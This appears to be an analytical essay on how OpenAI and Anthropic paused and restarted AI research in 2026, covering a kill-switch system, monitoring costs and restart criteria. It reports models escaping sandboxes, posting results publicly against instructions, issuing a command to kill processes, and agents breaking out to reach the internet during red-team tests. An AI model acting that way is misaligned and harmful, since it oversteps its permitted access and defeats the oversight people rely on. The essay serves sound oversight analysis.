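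Staff also need a working way to stop the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November. It gives each research job an identity number and checks whether the job may continue each time it requests more output from a model. Once someone orders a stop, the model can keep producing output for that job for at most 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests for output.

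A central control suits a research lab better than a stop button in each experiment, because researchers keep rewriting their experiments and could accidentally break the button. Control Room covers evaluations as well as training.

Raj also reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. This requirement goes well beyond the September guidelines for RL training. It could give small experiments the approval step they have lacked, depending on who approves the cases and how closely they read them. If one broad case covers hundreds of jobs, the requirement may not add much review.

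CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying job may keep running after the model's output stops. A program an agent has already launched could therefore continue, and stopping the model doesn't withdraw a file it has published. Staff need a separate way to shut down the computers the agents were using. CIOL adds that OpenAI has released no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many stops were false alarms.

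### Five pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their experimental work several times in 2026. In their accounts, the companies write that "we" paused and "we" resumed, without naming the person or committee that made either decision.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Evidence before restart | Outside check before restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, before 20 July | The model left its sandbox and got around restrictions | Internal use of that model | Replays of earlier incidents with new safeguards | None reported |
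| OpenAI's RL pause, two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have Critical cyber capability | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Stronger isolation, attempts to defeat it, and wider monitoring | None reported |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run, held until 28 August | The same | That run | Smaller runs and evaluations to test safeguards and alignment | None reported |
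| Anthropic's evaluations and RL environments, August | Break-ins during outside testers' evaluations | External cyber evaluations, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk RL environments for several weeks | New live monitoring, stronger sandboxes and a search of past transcripts | None reported; a METR review was planned |
| OpenAI's frontier work, 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Escape attempts by teams of agents, followed by repairs | None reported |

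Pausing a run can't undo a public release of its results once other people have seen them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of a model that could work on one problem for days or weeks. The model was told to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and submitted them there. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already seen the method and went on to use it in their own entries.

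Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. In one of them, the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. A reviewer might have graded the command by what it was meant to do. Someone outside the team that wants to restart should make such judgements.

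A small replay also tests mainly for failures the company already knows about. It shows whether the safeguards would have caught the earlier behaviour, but a more capable or better-informed model may try something else. OpenAI noted that the model might not repeat the same actions in a replay. The company restored only limited access, which was sensible given the evidence, and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

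The causes of the August pause are a little less clear than the table suggests. OpenAI's post links the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to Astra, but the company told reporters that its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack specifically (Fortune, 2026). These accounts can both be true if the attack added urgency to work that OpenAI already thought necessary. Fortune described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety.

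OpenAI restarted Astra work in stages. By 18 August, some training and evaluations met the new security requirements, while a significant number of jobs remained paused. OpenAI said that day that it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before restarting its largest RL run. It restarted that run on 28 August without having published how much more evidence would be enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical on 1 September.

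Anthropic also restarted in parts. Its search of recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking through sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, though models had used several configuration mistakes. Most RL training had resumed by the end of August, but Anthropic kept some high-risk environments paused until people could review them by hand, and others until it had an updated monitor. Reporting these pauses is more informative than announcing only that work has resumed, because it shows that some environments didn't pass.

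OpenAI stopped far more than the run that went wrong on 20 September. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Some press accounts, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date the incident to 2 September, which would make the response look more than two weeks late.

The wider halt was the right response to a configuration error that might have affected other runs. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Staff fixed the weaknesses, tightened network security and improved the monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting training.

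This is the strongest restart evidence of the five, because the tests were hard enough to expose real failures, including a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on. But repairing the flaws that a test found doesn't show that none remain. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out a route that is difficult to exploit or one that is visible to the monitors. It would be better evidence if agents made a new round of attempts after the last repair and none escaped.

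The separate pilot review by METR and Redwood did not provide the missing outside check. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

### What the monitoring and delays cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a job needs, which gives a rough idea of how much extra computing it takes to be able to stop a run quickly. If an evaluation uses 10,000 hours of chip time to run the model, monitoring it would take about 2,000 more. The figure applies only to the work being monitored, not to all of OpenAI's computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing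 it monitors. OpenAI says it won't pass the cost on to customers.

The delays may matter more to researchers. The two-week RL pause and the 11-day halt add up to 25 days, and some jobs stayed stopped for longer while engineers moved them to safer environments. OpenAI describes great cost and delays to its frontier research but gives no total. At Anthropic, the security work that began in April took researchers away from training and paused most new product features.

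A pause can also delay safety research, which often needs the same models and computers. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment work to its new environments first. Giving this work priority could encourage teams to describe their own work as safety research, so somebody should check that the description is accurate.

A 20% monitoring overhead over ten weeks uses about as much computing power as two weeks of the monitored work. Good monitoring won't prevent every pause, but it lets a company stop one run early, before an incident forces it to stop everything. Neither company's figures include the work Hugging Face staff had to do to investigate the July attack.

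### Whether commercial pressure ends a pause

A sceptic could say that a pause with no agreed restart criteria lasts only until the company needs the model. The company chooses the evidence, decides whether it is sufficient, and loses money every day it waits. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (August 2026) asked whether financial ambitions would override the labs' safety concerns, and noted that in February Anthropic had softened its own commitment to pause.

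Some evidence supports this suspicion. The July restart came within days of agents taking over a server, and executives had reportedly put release dates ahead of employees' warnings about monitoring. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reported. No court has tested that claim.

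The pauses don't entirely fit the accusation. In August, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said jobs would stay stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Some jobs stayed stopped after others had resumed. In the autumn, agents found real flaws and OpenAI fixed them before restarting. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a product it could have sold. These would be odd choices if only money mattered, although a company might also accept a short delay to avoid another embarrassing attack.

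Fixing every restart condition in advance also has a practical drawback. Nobody knows before an incident which barrier will fail, so precise criteria can make a bad restart look rigorous. A lab that had promised in June to resume once it had repaired the server would have kept that promise by resuming on 7 July, before anyone had examined why the agents attacked the server.

But a lab can set some conditions for restarting beforehand. It can name who may restart the work, require a known cause and a new round of escape attempts, and give an outsider time to object. On the day the pause begins, it can add conditions that fit the incident, since it knows what went wrong and the delay is not yet expensive. If it later relaxes a condition, it can record who did so and why.

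Anthropic has already done part of this. When it moved staff to security work in April, it set "strict exit criteria" that each team had to meet before returning to its old job, and most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic hasn't published those criteria, but their existence is some evidence that a fast-moving lab can set them.

The public record doesn't show whether commercial pressure ended any of the five pauses, because neither company published restart criteria that an outsider could compare with the results. The next restart would be much easier to judge if the company gave METR or another evaluator a dated list of criteria on the first day of the pause. The list would take perhaps an afternoon to write.
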